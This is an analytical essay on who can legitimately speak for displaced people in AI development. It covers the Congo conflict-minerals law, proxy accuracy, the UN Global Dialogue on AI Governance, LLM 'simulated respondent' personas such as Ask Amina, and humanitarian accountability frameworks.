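Western campaigners who spoke for people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo succeeded, at least in Washington. In July 2010, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Section 1502 requires companies to check and report whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products could have financed armed groups in or around the Congo.

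Two organisations, the American Enough Project and the British Global Witness, led the campaign. Rubenstein writes in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014) that they also helped to write the section and influenced who spoke at an official discussion of how to apply it. Enough has denied involvement in that discussion.

Before the law passed, many Congolese and American academics and activists had warned that companies would stop buying from the Congo, leaving tens of thousands of miners without work. They also argued that minerals played only a small part in the fighting. Rubenstein thought they had turned out to be largely right, but she called the evidence contested.

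Later studies mostly support the critics. Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, compared infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with those elsewhere, before and after the law. They estimated that the law raised the probability of infant death by at least 143 percent, probably because mothers could afford less health care. Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017) found that fighting shifted towards mines producing gold, which is easier to smuggle than the other minerals, and that looting of civilians increased. An armed group that lives by taxing a mine has some reason to keep the miners safe, but may turn to robbery when the mine closes.

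*More legislation, more violence?* (2018), by Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt, extended the analysis to 2015. It estimated that, in an area with an average number of gold mines, the law increased battles by 44 percent, looting by 51 percent and violence against civilians by 28 percent. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence.

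Less than two months after the law passed, the Congolese president banned mining in the eastern provinces for half a year, so researchers can't fully separate the law's effects from the ban's in these estimates. Armed groups became less common at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines than at gold mines, which the campaigners could count as a partial success. But they had promised less violence overall, and the evidence suggests that violence increased.

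### Bad representation or misuse of power?

Enough and Global Witness seem to have represented the miners badly, but they could reply that they never claimed to represent anyone and only offered expert advice. Most such groups would say the same. In one survey Rubenstein cites, fewer than 10 percent of international organisations claimed to speak for the global South.

Rubenstein answers that the real fault is misusing power, which an organisation can do whether or not it claims to represent anybody. She describes four common misuses, which the table applies to an aid agency that advises an AI company.

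| Misuse | In the Congo | In advice on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously harming poor people's basic interests | Miners lost their income | The agency backs a ban on discussing smugglers' routes, and people drown for lack of a warning |
| Displacing people with a better claim to speak | Lawmakers heard little from Congolese groups | The agency takes the only seat on an advisory board |
| Keeping the power to interfere in people's lives without having to consider their views | The campaigners could influence the law with no pressure to listen to miners | The agency can block refugees' proposals, even if it never does |
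| Exploiting a weak bargaining position | No clear example | The agency pays a refugee group a pittance to endorse its report |

The third misuse can affect people even when the powerful do nothing. The Congolese activist Eric Kajemba said he was unhappy with both organisations, but that they were "very influential, and we are ready to work with them". A refugee group that hopes for an agency's next grant may be just as careful not to offend it.

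Avoiding the second misuse sometimes means doing less. Rubenstein points out that international organisations are often second-best representatives, because they know less about local conditions than local groups do, and because the people affected can't punish them. An ordinary representative should try to represent people as well as possible, whereas a second-best one should often step back and help someone else to speak. An agency with a seat on an AI company's board could give the seat to a refugee association, although it might then have to pay for the association's travel and research.

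Oxfam's work in Ghana shows how others can keep a powerful outsider in check. In 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations published a report arguing that the state had greatly exaggerated how many people its health insurance covered. Officials attacked the report, but later changed their method and produced a much lower figure. Ghanaians had not elected Oxfam, but Ghana was a working democracy, and its officials and local organisations could argue with Oxfam. The Congolese miners had no comparable influence in Washington, and refugees have none over an AI company in California.

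The Congo case also has faults under each of the other theories. Montanaro requires that the miners be able to authorise and dismiss the campaigners, but they could do neither. Salkin would expect anyone in the campaigners' role to take account of Congolese dissent, and they did not do so enough. American lawmakers shared the blame because they chose whom to treat as experts. Surrogate accountability fares worst, because the campaigners did get a powerful government to pressure companies on behalf of the Congolese. If a surrogate misunderstands what people need, its power makes the mistake more harmful.

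Global Witness published research from seven mining communities in 2012, but the law had passed two years earlier. In 2010, the campaigners needed to ask miners what would happen if the buyers left along with the armed groups. Asking only "Do you want armed groups to leave?" would not have been enough, since nearly everyone would have said yes.

### How accurate are proxies?

Hardly anyone has tested whether aid workers, refugee leaders or emigrants can predict what displaced people would say, least of all about AI. The closest evidence, from other settings, is not encouraging.

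For its *World Development Report 2015*, the World Bank asked its staff what poor people believed, then asked poor people. Forty-two percent of the staff predicted that most poor people in Nairobi would agree that vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilisation, but only 11 percent of the poor people sampled agreed. Staff also expected far more poor people in Jakarta and Lima to feel helpless about their future than actually did.

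Local leaders know more about their communities than outsiders do, but they also have their own preferences. In *Direct democracy and resource allocation* (2017), Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov studied 250 Afghan villages that had money for development projects. A random half chose projects by secret ballot and the rest at customary meetings. The ballot results reflected what ordinary villagers wanted, while local elites influenced what the meetings chose. Villagers were also more satisfied with the ballots. An AI developer who asks a camp's elders about the residents' views may similarly learn mostly about the elders' own.

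Even close relatives often misjudge what a person would want. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which proxies predicted which medical treatment a patient would want if no longer able to decide, and the predictions were right 68 percent of the time. Proxies were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. A refugee association that fully passes Montanaro's test has a right to speak for its members because they chose it, but it might still be wrong about what they want, so it has to ask them.

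Elections offer a rough comparison between emigrants and people at home. In Moldova's 2024 presidential run-off, voters inside the country narrowly preferred Alexandr Stoianoglo, but more than 80 percent of those who voted abroad chose the incumbent, Maia Sandu, who won. In Turkey's run-off the year before, about two-thirds of those who voted in Germany backed President Erdoğan, compared with 52 percent of all voters. Both groups of emigrants favoured the incumbent more than people at home did, but the incumbents' politics were quite different, so no standard correction for emigrants' views would work in both cases.

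Asking more proxies of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If their guesses share a bias b and also vary individually by s, the typical error of the average of n guesses is

√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose 40 percent of people in a besieged town want a chatbot to pass on unconfirmed reports of attacks. Emigrants guess 60 percent on average, so their shared bias (b) is 20 points, and their individual guesses typically vary around that average by another 20 points (s). One emigrant's guess is typically off by 28 points, and the average of 100 guesses by 20, because averaging removes only the individual variation. Asking six randomly chosen people in the town for their own views would be just as accurate as averaging the 100 guesses. If the shared bias were only 5 points, the 100 emigrants' average would be as accurate as interviewing about 80 people in the town.

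A developer can't tell which of these situations it is in without a test. It could ask emigrants, aid workers and refugee leaders to predict the results of an upcoming survey, then compare their predictions with the answers. This would cost little, and the developer would learn whom to rely on for similar questions when nobody can get into the town. Predicting answers about food well would be weak evidence that a proxy can predict answers about religion, and a proxy's knowledge may get worse as a siege goes on.

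### Who spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue?

In July 2026, more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes it as the first forum on the subject open to all states under a UN General Assembly mandate. The United Nations promoted it as the first time "every country has a seat at the table of AI".

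Giving every country a seat does little for people whose own government drove them out. Sudan, Syria and Afghanistan all belong to the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries that made a joint statement with China. EJIL: Talk! notes that the statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did mention human rights, so Uruguay might have voiced more of a Sudanese refugee's concerns than the bloc that includes Sudan did.

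Other people spoke for those who were absent. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for greater access for the billions of people AI has left out. APC (2026), an international network of civil society groups, gave a keynote address. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. The range of contributors was much wider than at most AI summits, but a submission from an office in Nairobi may reveal little about what people in Kakuma want.

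In their own assessment, the *Civil Society Read Out Report* (Global Network Initiative, 2026), five civil society coalitions write that women and Indigenous peoples had too little representation, and ask the UN to help people from the global South get visas. They also want organisations of marginalised people, including ethnic groups, Indigenous peoples, workers, women, LGBTIQ+ people and youth, to take part effectively. They do not list displaced people, who often have the greatest difficulty getting a visa.

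The coalitions also speak for the 2.2 billion people they count as offline. They call for collecting more data about these people to build AI, with consent and under the communities' control. Many offline people might welcome this, since better data could lead to a chatbot that understands their language. But a family in hiding might prefer to stay out of the data. Requiring consent would protect the family only if they could refuse safely and without losing aid.

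Aneja and Gupta found that the use of AI in war and in domestic surveillance was largely missing from the discussions. The UN discusses military AI in other forums, but people under bombardment would be unlikely to treat it as a separate issue. Governments that use such systems have good reason to keep them off the agenda, so these governments are poor proxies for the people the systems target.

UNHCR was also in Geneva that week, at a separate event, the AI for Good Summit. Its *Hate speech and misinformation are creating real-world harm for displaced people* (2026) called for refugee perspectives in AI governance and for content moderation that works in less common languages. It also warned that false stories about the agency's work could damage its fundraising. That concern is legitimate because refugees benefit from a well-funded agency, but some of them might also want to discuss how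 to publish true complaints about it.

The agency sometimes helps refugees attend such events themselves. In May, it helped five young refugee innovators go to an AI summit in Nairobi (UNHCR, 2026). It is unclear whether any displaced people spoke for others at the Global Dialogue. The UN can bring refugees to Geneva, since more than 300 took part in the Global Refugee Forum there in December 2023, a meeting about the same size as the Global Dialogue.

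Attendance alone would not have given them much influence. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which organisers invite civil society groups to speak but leave them out of agenda-setting and decision-making. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, civil society groups could not attend on the day the Indian prime minister spoke. The Global Dialogue cannot enforce anything, and Aneja and Gupta note that the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, stayed away.

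Letting the public take part directly would reduce the need for spokespeople, and *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) urged this before the event. For displaced people, the organisers could pay for assemblies in several camps before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and let each assembly choose who presents its conclusions. Those delegates would have a mandate to speak for the camps that chose them, which neither UNHCR nor the refugees' home governments can claim.

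### Designing with the charity instead of the people it helps

Proxies also take part in designing AI tools. *AMINA* (Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed, 2026) describes the design of an AI assistant for charitable groups that Iranian emigrants run, mostly to help people in Iran. Sanctions and political suspicion make the groups' work hard. One group lost access to its PayPal account after donors wrote "Iran" in their comments, and others cannot register as charities, so they don't get the software and discounts that registered charities do.

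The researchers interviewed 27 leaders and active members of 17 groups in Canada, Europe, the UK and the US. Nine people then joined a two-hour design session, and seven practitioners tried a mock-up.

| Who took part in the design session | Number |
|---|---|
| Charity executives and volunteers | 6 |
| Frequent donors | 3 |
| People who receive the charities' help | 0 |

Mokhberi and colleagues followed design justice, an approach in which the people most affected by a technology should lead its design. They took those people to be the charity workers and their communities. That choice is reasonable for an assistant that drafts reports and reminds volunteers of their tasks, and the paper acknowledges the absence of the people who receive help as a limitation. But the assistant would also handle those people's stories, photographs and personal details, so its design affects them too.

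The donors in the session wanted detailed accounts, frequent updates, photographs and an explanation of how each charity chooses whom to help. Charity staff found this reporting exhausting and hoped the assistant would make it easier. One practitioner who tried the mock-up liked the idea of reminders to upload documents, because her team was always talking about sharing more photos. Nobody in the session could say how it feels to appear in these photos. A mother who receives food might be proud to be in one, or she might dread her neighbours seeing it.

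The charities' public image is also a poor guide to who belongs to them. Some Iranians abroad suspect that visibly religious people have ties to the Iranian government. One participant said their group usually asks members who wear headscarves, including its president, to stay away from events and social media. A developer who looked for spokespeople there would miss these members.

The practitioners did notice some dangers to the people they help. One asked whether it would feel safe to enter the details of, for example, Afghans at risk of deportation from Iran, and said they would need assurance. Mokhberi and colleagues concluded that the assistant should tell users how it protects privacy. An Afghan family might instead have asked that charities never write down their names.

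## Can a language model stand in for people who cannot be asked?

A developer who cannot reach anyone in a besieged town, and has no good human proxy, can still prompt a language model to answer as a resident would. A model prompted to answer as a member of a given group is called a simulated respondent. Using one requires no travel or interpreter. Researchers can measure how closely its answers resemble those of real members of the group only where someone has also asked them.

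### Building a respondent

The simplest method is a persona prompt. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 up to 14 facts, such as age, religion, job and home language, about a person who had answered a survey in Singapore. They told the model that a researcher was visiting and asked it the survey's questions. They did this for all 2,012 people in the survey, so they could compare each simulated answer with the real person's. Each simulated questionnaire cost at most one cent, compared with about $57 in fieldwork for each villager in GiveWell's survey.

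A persona prompt relies on what the model learned in training. Retrieval adds newer or more local information by searching a collection of documents for the passages closest to the question and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. If someone asks about water, the model might receive a paragraph from an aid report on broken pumps and a forum post about queues, then write a first-person answer based on both.

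Researchers test the model by asking it questions from a survey that is not in the store and counting how often its answers match the ones people gave. They also need a baseline, the score that a much simpler method such as guessing would get. Without it, they can't tell whether a score of 80 percent is good, because guessing might score 30 percent or 85.

### Ask Amina

Albrecht's recommendation that communities approve what AI systems say in their name comes from a United Nations University working paper, published in May 2025, that also introduced two such systems. Ask Amina plays a middle-aged woman in Metche, a camp in eastern Chad where most residents are Masalit people who fled the war in Darfur, in western Sudan. Ask Abdalla plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that many of the camp's residents fled.

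An avatar service gave Amina a face and a voice. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* shows a woman in a blue blazer who tells the reporter, "I'm hanging in there, yeah." AI agents filled her document store by searching on their own for several dozen surveys, reports and articles, and about as many cultural items, including folklore, religious texts, local news and posts from diaspora forums. Albrecht calls them "anthropologist agents", though they could not visit anyone. Fighters had destroyed phone and internet infrastructure in Darfur, so the people Amina represents probably wrote very little of this material. Much of it must come from aid agencies and emigrants, so Amina has the same blind spots as those human proxies.

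Albrecht tested Amina on 20 questions based on four sources outside the store. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees. Amina got 16 right. The paper calls this a preliminary pilot and warns that Amina may answer the same question differently next time.

With only 20 questions, the 95 percent interval around that score runs from about 58 to 92 percent. The interval should be even wider, because three of the questions reuse a figure that another question had already tested. A simple guesser would have scored nearly as well.

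| Type of question | Number | Amina's correct answers | Simple guess | Guesser's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 12 | 8 | Always say yes | 10 |
| Choice of three or four options | 6 | 6 | Pick at random | About 2 |
| Open | 2 | 2 | Say "food aid" and "the war" | 2 |
| All | 20 | 16 | | About 14 |

Amina's advantage was mainly on the multiple-choice questions, where the scoring was generous. When asked which of four dangers it had faced on the journey to Chad, Amina named three and received the point.

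Some of the answers counted as wrong may not have been mistakes. Two of the four sources date from 2021, two years before the war that Amina supposedly fled, and they account for three of the four wrong answers. On one question, the expected answer was that Amina had anaemia, because over 80 percent of those surveyed did. Amina replied that it had no diagnosis. Because nutrition surveys usually detect anaemia with a blood test, many real refugees might have given the same answer.

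Other answers may have been right for the wrong reason. Amina told the tester that "nearly 90 per cent" of the refugees were women and children. The source for that question, a Norwegian Refugee Council news item, gives 90 percent. A woman in the camp would probably not know the percentage. The model probably got the figure from another document or from its training, and Albrecht acknowledges that outsiders cannot check what commercial models were trained on.

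The 20 questions were all about conditions and experiences, such as food, schooling and reasons for fleeing, rather than values. Two did call for a judgment, but the expected answers were not based on refugees' judgments. Because 83 percent of children in the camp had no access to school, Amina got a point for calling lack of education their biggest challenge, though their parents might have put hunger first. Amina would answer a question about how a chatbot should treat someone in hiding just as fluently, but the test doesn't show whether its answer would match refugees' views.

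For factual questions, an aid worker would often do better to read the reports in the store, which include dates and percentages. One report found that 58 percent of refugees had borrowed money. Amina reduced this to one woman who had borrowed, which hides the 42 percent who had not.

### Ask Abdalla

Albrecht tested Abdalla in a mock negotiation over aid convoys to the city of El Fasher. Abdalla insisted that military escorts were essential, then in the next reply welcomed a monitoring scheme "without military involvement". The paper describes this mix of resistance and cooperation as typical of talks with armed groups, but it doesn't compare Abdalla with a real commander. A mediator who practised on Abdalla might expect a real commander to give way as quickly.

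The two personas also talked to each other about what would make life better in the region. Abdalla praised Amina's concern for pregnant women. Amina urged him to act on his words but found it "encouraging to see someone in his position advocating for these changes", although Human Rights Watch has accused the RSF of ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity in Darfur. Albrecht sees the "surprising points of agreement" as possible common ground. It seems more likely that the personas agreed because models from the same company wrote both parts, and developers train such models to be agreeable. The Israeli and Palestinian peace activists' agreement was evidence of common ground because each group could have refused it.

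### Is a persona better than no data?

Albrecht's strongest argument is about places where nobody can run a survey. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, interviews in West Africa were dangerous and slow, and aid workers who knew little about local approaches to health struggled to contain the disease. A persona might have given them some useful warnings. Albrecht also points out that people sometimes shape their answers to please whoever controls the aid, as Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh seem to have done. A persona doesn't depend on aid, but it will repeat such answers if they appear in the surveys it draws on.

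A rough answer is better than none if the people using it know how rough it is. Albrecht suggests that Amina's answers could help persuade donors to put certain groups first. That would be risky because a wrong answer could divert food from people who need it more. The paper also suggests consulting a persona before writing a questionnaire for real people, which is much safer because those people can still correct its mistakes.

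It is also rare to have no data at all. In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) compared the average answers of six language models with those of small random samples of people from a large survey in Argentina, Britain, China and the United States, to see which came closer to the whole population's average.

| People in the handful | How often they came closer than the models |
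|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | More than 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

Ivetta and colleagues found that even most of the unrepresentative groups they tried, such as three upper-class people with only primary schooling, beat the models more often than not. So sixteen people who happen to have working phones in a besieged town may also beat a model, though they are not a random sample. The models tested are now old, and it may take a larger group to beat newer ones. Still, an agency that can phone twenty people should do so before it uses a model persona.

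The aid workers, mediators and development experts who saw the personas at a workshop had a different objection. *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports that one asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of them can tell their own stories. Others said that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Albrecht replies that personas should complement contact with refugees, not replace it. The working paper goes further and says that personas could replace older methods in high-risk situations. Some organisations rule out the practice altogether. Liberty in North Korea, which works with North Korean refugees, says in its *AI Policy* that it does not use AI to simulate refugees' stories.

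Albrecht wants refugee-led organisations from Darfur to review Amina and have real power to approve or change it, but reports no such review of the version tested. Their approval would give Amina some of the authorisation that a human spokesperson needs. But they couldn't check all of Amina's answers in advance, as they could a written statement, because a persona keeps producing new ones. They would have to keep reading transcripts and be able to switch Amina off.

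### Right on average, wrong about people

Language models can be good at predicting averages. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on American social attitudes and on values in 63 countries. When asked what percentage of people would choose each answer, most of the models came fairly close to the real distributions, and very close for the American questions. But averages can be right even if no simulated person resembles a real one.

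Suppose researchers ask 100 displaced people whether they would trust official advice about going home, and whether they would trust their relatives' advice.

| | Trust officials only | Trust relatives only | Trust both | Trust neither | Total trusting officials | Total trusting relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Simulated people | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

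Each of these people would accept advice from one source and reject it from the other. The simulation gets both totals exactly right, but a developer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that half of them would accept advice from either source and that the other half could not be helped.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure of this problem called the respondent coverage gap. For each real person, they find the simulated person whose answers to 100 questions are most similar, and measure how far apart their answers are. They take the distance within which 95 percent of the real people have a match, then divide it by the same distance for matches between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated people resemble the population as closely as another sample of real people would.

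On two American surveys, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A crude program that drew each answer at random from the real totals, independently of the others, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. The program had an advantage because the models did not have those totals. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the totals, the models beat the program but still scored at least 1.13. Using 10,000 simulated people instead of 100 narrowed the gap for three of the models but did not close it, and the people left uncovered are by definition the unusual ones.

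Chen and colleagues found the same weakness when they checked individual answers. Their baseline was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people of the same age, sex, country and so on. On the values survey, the table matched 39 percent of people's answers, while models asked for a single answer matched 17 to 25 percent. On the American questions, the best model only did as well as the table.

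The models also greatly exaggerated how much group membership explains people's views. Among real Americans, political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks, but in one simulation they explained about 67 percent. A team that used the models to find the group with the strongest view on a question would pick the wrong group at least half the time. Larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. Some models already favour stereotypes about displaced people, so "displaced" may be an especially misleading word to put in a persona prompt.

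High scores in single-country studies need a baseline too. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, simulated the 1,482 people in a Chilean survey. Three models matched 94 percent of answers about trust in political parties, but models got only about half right on the state of the economy. The three models had identical scores on trust, and a program that gave the same answer for every person would get exactly those scores. If the models did this, the 94 percent shows only that nearly all the Chileans surveyed agree about trust in parties.

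In Singapore, Lam and colleagues found that simulated people's average answers were fairly accurate, but individual answers matched those of their real counterparts only about 40 percent of the time. The largest error was on a question about whether immigration had given asylum to persecuted people, scored from 0 for "disagree" to 2 for "agree". Real Singaporeans averaged 0.52, while simulated ones averaged 1.76 or 1.30, depending on the version of the test. Singapore does not accept refugees, so real respondents may have been describing their own country, while the simulated answers reflected immigration in general.

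A simulation that is wrong about every displaced person could still get the worldwide average almost right, and so could a survey that leaves them all out.

### Few tests on the people who matter here

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. One exception is *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), in which Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used language models to simulate a survey in Egypt and the United States, in Arabic and English. Prompting a model in a country's main language brought its answers closer to those of real respondents. The match was worse for people from under-represented groups and for sensitive subjects such as social values, which is discouraging for simulating displaced people's values.

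Language would be a further difficulty in Metche. Albrecht argues that AI can work across languages, except local ones with little written text. Masalit is probably one of these. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of simulated respondents in Lithuanian, explains that even human answers in two languages are not always comparable, and that this problem arises twice when a model trained mostly on English answers in another language.

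Simulations may add little even where there is plenty of data. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared two models with a survey of 30 European countries. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries gave better estimates than the models did, and changing the answer format could reverse the order in which a model ranked countries. An agency with no survey from one camp could try averaging survey answers from nearby camps.

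Apart from Amina's 20 questions, hardly any public test compares simulated displaced people with real ones. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) used simulated refugees for a different purpose, to test how well AI sorts interviews by what people need. A model wrote the 150 test transcripts in refugees' voices, with seven public quotes from refugees as a guide to style. The researchers had a good reason not to use real interviews, because the people interviewed had agreed to help plan aid, not to test software. But the benchmark can only measure how well AI understands refugees as another AI imagines them.

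### Nothing to check against

Developers most want to simulate people when they have no real answers from them, but they need real answers to check a simulation. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) argues that a persona should predict answers that researchers have held back from the people it represents. Nobody can run this test for people who have never been surveyed, and a good score elsewhere is only weak evidence that a simulation works for them. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) concludes that researchers must test each way of generating answers for each use, because a model's general ability does not show that its simulated answers are valid.

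Accuracy can drop sharply even within one country when the question is unfamiliar. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their company sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this result, but the result makes sense. Americans have answered the Trump question thousands of times in public polls, while hardly anyone has asked displaced Sudanese people how a chatbot should behave.

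As with human proxies, developers could test a persona's predictions against an upcoming survey, for example in a refugee camp whose data they had not used to build the persona. Ten such trials would give a realistic range of the errors to expect in an eleventh camp. The range might still be too narrow for a besieged town, because people who could not escape may be older, poorer or more closely watched than those who reached a camp. For the town, developers could record predictions during the siege and compare them with interviews when it ends. By then some residents will have died or changed their minds, and the results will come too late to inform decisions made during the siege.

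The Collective Intelligence Project plans to test regularly how well models predict the views of particular groups in many cultures, and which communities they misrepresent. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, describes using answers from the Global Dialogues for these tests. Published results would help developers see where not to trust a simulation. The participants come from an online panel, however, so the tests can reveal errors about young Kenyans with internet access but miss errors about Sudanese refugees without it.

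### Correcting a model with a few real answers

Instead of choosing between a simulation and a small survey, researchers can combine them:

corrected estimate = average simulated answer for everyone + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the people interviewed

Suppose an agency has a list of 10,000 camp residents with their ages, sexes and home districts. A model simulates them all, and 62 percent of the simulated residents want a chatbot to pass on unconfirmed reports of attacks. The agency then interviews 100 residents chosen at random. Forty say yes, but the model had predicted that 60 of them would. The corrected estimate is 62 + (40 − 60), or 42 percent.

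The same sum can be written as 40 + (62 − 60). The 40 comes from the interviews, and the model adds only 2 points, because the 100 people chosen probably include slightly too few who would say yes. If the model overestimates support by 20 points everywhere, the error is in both the 62 and the 60, and it cancels out.

What the model adds depends on how well it distinguishes one person from another. If ρ is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers, and researchers give the model the best possible weight, then n interviews become about as informative as

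n / (1 − ρ²)

interviews without a model. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 interviews are worth about 110, and with 0.6 they are worth about 156. A model that predicts the average perfectly but cannot tell people apart adds nothing, because the interviews already estimate the average. Current models are weakest at predicting individuals, so the gain will often be small. At $57 each, ten extra interviews would cost $570, which may be less than the cost of setting up the simulation. The method makes more sense where every interview puts somebody in danger.

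Researchers can improve the correlation by giving the model more information about each person. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes that simulations become more faithful when researchers train the model on survey answers or base each persona on an interview. Both methods need data from real respondents, so neither helps where there are none.

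A correction can work for a population as a whole and still fail its most disadvantaged people. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026) used a survey of 946 people in Florida about preparing for Hurricane Milton in 2024. After a disaster, surveys are often missing whole sections for the people hit hardest. The team hid sections of some people's answers and had a model predict them from other people's answers and a theory of how people respond to threats. The model's typical error was slightly smaller than that of the best standard method, and its average error was close to zero. But across the versions they tried, the predictions were too low for people with at least two disadvantages, such as a low income and a health problem. Predictions for everyone else were too high, so the errors cancelled out in the average.

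Wang and colleagues recommend reporting errors separately for each vulnerable group. Doing this for displaced people requires interviewing enough of them, because simulated interviews cannot make up for a shortage of real answers.

Even an accurate simulation would only give developers information. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), which presents a way to improve such simulations, warns against using them in place of public consultation or participatory research. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, expects AI to get better at imitating people's answers but regards asking real people as a core principle of polling. A developer that asks only the simulated Amina will not find out if a real woman in Metche changes her mind, objects to the question or refuses to answer.

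## What have humanitarian accountability frameworks achieved, and where do they fail?

Accountability to affected populations (AAP) is aid agencies' commitment to inform the people who receive aid, hear them and answer to them. For example, a woman in Metche who objects to something an agency has done should have somewhere to complain. Agencies have made such promises for about thirty years, often to people whom AI developers fail to reach, so their record gives developers some idea of what a promise to listen achieves.

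### From Goma to the Grand Bargain

After the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, about a million people fled to camps around Goma, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Cholera and dysentery killed some 50,000 of them within weeks. Men who had organised the genocide took control of many camps, and of the food that agencies delivered there. In 1996 a joint evaluation for the donor governments criticised the agencies' performance and the lack of any way to hold them to account. British agencies then explored the idea of an ombudsman, an independent office that could hear refugees' complaints about any agency. By 2003 aid agencies had dropped the idea in favour of standards they would apply to themselves.

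In 2011 the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together the heads of the UN's aid agencies, the Red Cross movement and the main charity networks, endorsed five commitments on accountability to affected populations (AAP). They covered leadership, transparency, complaints, participation and the design of programmes. In 2016, large donors and agencies signed the Grand Bargain, which promised a "participation revolution" that would bring aid recipients into the decisions that affect them. The committee revised its five commitments in 2017.

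*The Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability*, which dates from 2014, contains the most detailed promises. CHS Alliance, the network that manages checks against the standard, reports in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that over 4,000 people from aid organisations and communities in 90 countries contributed to a revision in 2024. The first of the revised standard's nine commitments is that people "can exercise their rights and participate in actions and decisions that affect them". This resembles the all-affected principle, applied to aid agencies instead of states. CHS Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 491 organisations have endorsed the standard.

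### One complaint, from report to reply

Suppose an agency's software records Halima and her sister-in-law, who have similar names and share a tent, as the same person. Halima's family then loses its place on the food list.

Under the standard, Halima should already know how to complain, because the agency must regularly check that people know how. It must also offer safe ways to complain that suit every group in the camp. These might be a desk at the distribution point, a phone line, and a worker who visits people who cannot leave their tents. A clerk at the desk writes down what happened and sends it to the food team. If Halima had reported a staff member for demanding sex in return for food, the clerk would have to send the report to trained investigators instead, who must put her safety and wishes first.

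The food team finds the mistake, restores the family's rations and tells Halima. Under the standard, the agency should then use the complaint to improve the programme, for instance by looking for other families with the same problem and changing how the software compares names. It should also tell people in the camp what it has changed.

People can drop out at every step of the complaints process. ALNAP, a network that studies how well aid works, found in its 2022 review of the humanitarian system that only about one in three recipients could give feedback or complain. ALNAP's *Crisis-affected populations' accountability and dignity* (2024), a briefing on that review, notes that agencies were more willing to collect feedback than to correct problems. Suppose the software wrongly removes 100 families. If a third of them can complain, half of those dare to, and the agency corrects half of the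 cases it hears about, around 8 families get their food back, but the agency could truthfully report that it had resolved half of the complaints it received.

### What recipients report

*Time to Listen* (2012), by Mary Anderson, Dayna Brown and Isabella Jean, is the broadest attempt to hear aid recipients in their own terms. Staff from more than 125 aid organisations held open conversations, without a questionnaire, with nearly 6,000 people in 20 countries. Most people wanted aid to work differently, and few asked for more of it. Many felt outsiders had decided what to bring before speaking to anyone. The sample was not random, so it cannot show what share of recipients felt this way. But the same complaints came up in very different countries, and politeness towards aid workers would have led people to complain less.

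Ground Truth Solutions surveys aid recipients using more standardised questions. ALNAP's *Putting people at the centre* cites Ground Truth Solutions' finding that only 36 percent of respondents in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic felt they could influence the humanitarian response. In 2023 ALNAP concluded that the participation revolution had not happened and that people who gave feedback were increasingly disillusioned.

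ALNAP's latest review of the humanitarian system, published in September 2026, covers 2022 to 2025. The Lowy Institute's *The aid system is doing less with less* reports some of its results. In 2025, 67 percent of aid practitioners rated the targeting of people in most urgent need as good or excellent, but only 51 percent of recipients agreed, and only 53 percent said the aid met their most important needs.

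Even these figures may be too favourable, because a survey of recipients leaves out people who have lost their aid. If a third of the people in a camp had lost their aid, and only 10 percent of that third approved of the targeting, approval across the whole camp would be about 37 percent instead of 51.

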